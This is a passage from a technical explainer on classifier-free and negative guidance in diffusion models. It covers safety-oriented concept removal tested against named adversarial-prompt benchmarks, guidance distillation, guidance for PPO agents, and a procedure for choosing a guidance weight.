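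The safety term is the difference between the unsafe and unconditional predictions, multiplied by a separate factor for each value in the image representation. This factor is zero wherever the conditional prediction exceeds the unsafe one by a chosen threshold, which limits changes to the parts of the picture that seem unsafe. Three of the four strength settings also delay the term by 7 to 15 steps to preserve the composition.

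Schramowski and colleagues tested the method on 4,703 prompts written by real users, generating ten images for each. Automatic detectors flagged 39% of the images generated without the method as inappropriate. The four settings reduced this to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%, while a plain negative prompt reduced it to 18%. The detectors' false-alarm rate was also about 9%, so many of the images flagged at the strongest setting may have been harmless. Only 1.5% of the prompts were toxic by an automatic measure, so blocking bad words would not have solved the problem.

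### Why pushing away does not specify where to go

If the sampler drew from the distribution that the subtraction formula suggests, each image's probability would be proportional to:

p(x | prompt) / p(negative | x)^n

The formula penalises resemblance to the negative prompt but contains no replacement for it. Suppose the prompt asks for a pet on a sofa and the negative prompt is "dog":

| | Dog | Cat | Empty sofa |
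|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images without negative guidance | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Probability that the image shows a dog | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Share at n = 1 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 93.8% |

Guidance away from "dog" favors an empty sofa over a cat because the empty sofa looks even less like a dog, although the user wanted a pet. Schramowski and colleagues found that guidance strength had a similar effect when they steered away from nudity. The medium setting tended to produce a bikini, and stronger settings added more clothing, such as a dress, although the unsafe concept mentioned neither garment. Users who know what they want in place of the unwanted content should therefore put it in the positive prompt.

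Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, replace the division with an explicit target:

p(x) · (1 − p(negative | x))^λ

In the sofa example with λ = 3, this gives 0.2% dogs, 71.9% cats and 27.9% empty sofas. Once an image is unlikely to show a dog, making it even less dog-like brings almost no further benefit, so the remaining images keep roughly their original proportions. To reach the target, Takagi and Sugiyama run many samples together, train a small classifier during sampling to recognise the unwanted content, and reweight the samples. The result approaches the target as the number of samples grows, if the classifier is accurate. A few example images can define unwanted content that no prompt describes, such as a set of copyrighted pictures.

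### Newer tests of negative guidance

The exact score for avoiding a concept requires a guidance strength n of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the noisy image contains the concept. This is 0.01 when p is 1%, 1 when p is 50% and 9 when p is 90%. A fixed n is therefore too strong for images that probably don't contain the concept and too weak for images that clearly do. Dynamic negative guidance (DNG) estimates this ratio at each step, but when p is close to 1, small errors in the estimate of p cause large changes in n. If the estimate changes from 99% to 99.9%, n rises from 99 to 999.

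*Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ratio. Its method, CRG, measures whether the conditional prediction is closer to the negative prediction than to the unconditional one, and adds up this evidence over the steps. CRG leaves the image alone while the total is below a threshold, and pushes harder the further the total rises above it.

They tested several defences meant to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from generating nudity, using prompts that attackers had optimised to get around such defences. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced nudity, according to an image classifier. The last column is the FID between defended and undefended images for 1,000 harmless captions, so a lower value means less unwanted change.

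| Defence | Ring-A-Bell (three sets) | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diff | Change to harmless images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5–92.6 | 85.4 | 65.5 | 94.9 | |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 68.5–80.0 | 78.8 | 50.7 | 88.5 | 62.6 |
| Fixed negative prompt | 16.8–21.1 | 33.8 | 18.3 | 45.3 | 51.7 |
| DNG | 20.0–22.1 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 56.0 |
| ESD (fine-tuning) | 2.1–5.3 | 15.2 | 29.6 | 24.2 | 53.4 |
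| CRG | 1.1–2.1 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 16.4 | 36.1 |

Safe Latent Diffusion reduced inappropriate images from ordinary users' prompts but stopped few of these attacks. CRG did best on five of the six sets and changed harmless images least. Violence was harder to remove, and 25–30% of attacks seeking violent images still succeeded against CRG. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to CRG may get past it, and that the method depends on a well-chosen negative prompt.

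In a test that used negative guidance to remove Van Gogh's style, the measured effect on other artists' styles depended on the judge. GPT-4o recognised those other styles in 90% of the original images but only 78% of those made with CRG. Thirty human judges found no such loss, recognising them in 80% of the original images and 82% of the CRG images.

The timing of a negative prompt also matters. *VSF* (2025) reports that Ban and colleagues found that a negative prompt acts with a delay, cancelling unwanted content once it has begun to appear. They found that applying it too early could even cause the content it was meant to prevent, and that starting it later worked better.

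### Building the weight into the network

Guidance distillation removes the second network evaluation by training a new network, the student, to imitate the guided output of the original, the teacher. Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, did this in two stages:

1. Add noise to a training image and draw a random weight w from a chosen range. Compute the teacher's guided prediction, and train the student to reproduce it in one evaluation, with w as an extra input.
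2. Train a new student to cover two sampling steps in one. Repeat this with each student as the next teacher, halving the number of steps every time.

A guided run with 48 steps takes 96 network evaluations. The first stage cuts this to 48, and a four-step student needs only four.

Meng and colleagues found that the weight could stay adjustable with little loss of quality. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels and w = 1.3, the teacher's FID was 2.36 with 1,024 steps. A four-step student trained on weights from 1 to 5 had an FID of 2.17, and one trained only for w = 1.3 had an FID of 2.34. With a single step, however, the adjustable student's FID was 14.85.

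Some developers fix the weight instead. The generator in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (2023) was trained at one guidance weight, so users cannot choose another. *Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models* (2024) uses w = 1 for distillation and applies guidance afterwards, so users can still choose the weight. The paper reports that sampling paths become more complex at higher weights, which makes them harder to imitate.

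Even when the weight remains an input, the student returns only the combined prediction, so the deployer can no longer replace the blank prompt with a negative one, or project and rescale the difference between two predictions. The weight's useful range may also shrink. According to *CFG Scale*, a guide from the image-model host Runware, changing the setting affects images much less on distilled FLUX models than on Stable Diffusion 1.5. High values don't oversaturate colours as they do on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but they also give less control over the prompt. Some models on Runware therefore offer a second setting for ordinary guidance with two predictions.

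Negative prompts are particularly problematic in models that use very few sampling steps. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) reports that the positive and negative predictions diverge in these models, and that subtracting one from the other causes severe artefacts. The paper instead applies negative guidance inside the network's attention layers, which combine information from the text and different parts of the image. This method requires access to those layers but no retraining.

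### Training a model to need no guidance

A developer can also skip the guided teacher. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Generation Without Guidance*, start by rearranging the guidance formula:

conditional = (1/w) · guided + (1 − 1/w) · unconditional

No dataset contains examples of the guided distribution, but ordinary training data can teach the conditional prediction. Chen and colleagues therefore have the network output the guided prediction directly. They mix this output with the unconditional prediction, as in the formula, and train the mixture to match the true noise. In the earlier single-pixel example, the unconditional value was 0.2 and the conditional value was 0.5. At w = 3, the mixture equals 0.5 only if the network outputs 1.1, the guided value. The network receives 1/w as an input, so users can still choose the weight.

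Each training update takes about 19% longer, but sampling takes half as much compute. Fine-tuning DiT-XL, an ImageNet model, for 2% of its original training length gave an FID of 1.99 with one evaluation per step, compared with 2.11 for ordinary guidance. The method also worked for models that generate images token by token.

*Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (Tang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective for the same purpose. Its model also samples twice as fast as a guided one, and it reached an FID of 1.34 on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels. Both methods move the work from the deployer to the developer, so they help only people who can train the model or obtain a version that someone else has trained.

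### Adding a guidance weight to ordinary PPO agents

Most reinforcement-learning policies do not generate actions by removing noise. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control*, gave such policies a guidance weight. They worked with PPO, which improves a policy through trial and error and produces the probabilities of all actions in one evaluation. The condition is the situation itself. For the unconditional prediction, a learned blank replaces the situation, and the network returns the actions it tends to take overall:

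guided(action | situation) ∝ unconditional(action)^(1 − w) · conditional(action | situation)^w

For continuous actions, guidance shifts the average action but leaves the spread unchanged. If the policy's overall average for a motor command is 0.1 and its average in the current situation is 0.5, a guidance weight of 1.5 moves the average to 0.7.

Qi and colleagues trained five agents on each of eight simulated tasks. Condition dropout helped on the two simple tasks with discrete actions but gave mixed results on the six continuous ones, so they also trained without dropout, letting the agents act at w = 1.1 so that training would update both predictions. The table shows these agents' average rewards on the continuous tasks after a million training steps.

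| Task | Ordinary PPO | w = 1 | w = 1.2 | w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,847 | 2,220 | 2,108 | 1,650 |
| Hopper | 2,143 | 1,604 | 2,049 | 1,975 |
| Humanoid | 661 | 614 | 657 | 512 |
| Inverted pendulum | 865 | 836 | 959 | 995 |
| Pusher | −55.8 | −48.1 | −49.9 | −55.3 |
| Walker2d | 3,056 | 2,296 | 3,509 | 2,254 |

On every task, at least one guidance weight beat ordinary PPO, but this compares the best of several weights with a single baseline, and the results varied widely between agents. Hopper's best weight scored 2,162 with a 95% interval of ±1,123, so its 19-point gain is not evidence of an improvement. Part of the improvement from w = 1 to 1.2 comes from returning to the guidance strength used in training. Running both predictions during training roughly doubled the computation.

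The clearest gains came early in training on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the maximum score is 500. After 100,000 steps, ordinary PPO averaged 271, while the guided agent scored 338 at w = 1 and 459 at w = 20. With further training, the gap nearly closed. Higher weights may simply have made the agent choose its preferred action more consistently. If the unconditional policy takes all actions equally often, guidance just raises the conditional probabilities to the power w, which is the same as lowering the sampling temperature. A comparison with low-temperature PPO would show how much guidance adds.

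### Guidance, temperature, selection and fine-tuning

A language model's sampler divides all the logits by a number called the temperature. Lowering the temperature favours tokens that were already likely, while guidance favours tokens that the prompt made more likely. In the earlier three-token example, halving the temperature raises the probability of "The" from 72% to 88%, whereas doubling the guidance weight makes "Wow" the most likely token. Chen and colleagues note that dividing the output by a constant generally works poorly for image models, even those that generate tokens much as language models do.

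Best-of-n selection generates n outputs and keeps the one that a person or an automatic scorer prefers. If 10% of outputs are good, at least one of eight will be good 57% of the time. Generating eight outputs takes eight full runs, while guidance takes the equivalent of about two, but best-of-n works on any service that returns outputs. It can also work better when guidance steers outputs away from the intended result. On negation prompts that Mochi had failed, trying a new seed repaired more videos than doubling the guidance weight.

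| Control | Extra cost | How to undo it | Access needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Up to double per output | Set w to 1 | Both predictions or a provider's setting | Amplifies unwanted differences between the predictions |
| Temperature | Almost none | Restore the old value | Logits or a provider's setting | Repeats common outputs when low, makes more mistakes when high |
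| Best of n | n outputs plus scoring | Stop selecting | Finished outputs | Picks outputs that the scorer overrates |
| Fine-tuning | Training, then none per output | Reload the old weights | Model weights or a training service | Changes behaviour on unrelated inputs |

Fine-tuning is the only one of these that can teach the model something new. It also made Llama follow system prompts better than guidance did, so guidance makes most sense when the training data or budget is lacking, or when different users need different strengths. Guidance also requires fewer training runs to compare settings. For each offline task, Frans and colleagues needed four runs to compare temperatures of advantage-weighted regression, but only one to compare guidance weights. They still had to test every weight, and on a real robot the testing may take more resources than the training.

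### How to choose a weight

The best weight depends on the model, the task and sometimes the individual prompt, so a deployer has to measure it:

1. Find the setting that corresponds to w = 1. Generate with the same seed at two different settings to check that the software doesn't ignore the number.
2. Choose one measure for the target, such as how often images contain everything in the prompt. Then choose several measures that should not get worse, and decide how much decline in each is acceptable. For images, these could be colour saturation, variety across seeds, gender balance and near copies of training pictures. For text, they could be factual accuracy and fluency, and for a robot, speed, contact force and failed attempts.
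3. Collect typical prompts, difficult ones and some that have nothing to do with the target. Use the same prompts and seeds at every weight.
4. Sweep upward from 1. For language models, 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 are reasonable first values. Image models often need higher weights, while robots call for smaller steps and a first round in simulation.
5. Compare individual prompts as well as averages, because some prompts do worse under guidance even when the average improves. Count how many failures each weight repairs and how many successes it breaks.
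6. Stop raising the weight before any side measure passes its limit, and keep the lowest weight that achieves nearly all of the gain. If the target is still improving at that point, try a guidance interval or rescaling.
7. Test the chosen weight on new prompts and seeds, since the best of several weights always looks somewhat better than it is. Repeat the sweep after changing the model, the sampler or the number of steps.

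An improvement on a small test can be due to chance. If a higher guidance weight fixes 12 of 100 prompts and breaks 5, the success rate rises by 7 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 14% of the time even if the weight made no difference.

A deployer who ran such a sweep on the LLaDA prompts described earlier would probably choose w = 1.5, which gave nearly all of the gain in success and the most fluent text.
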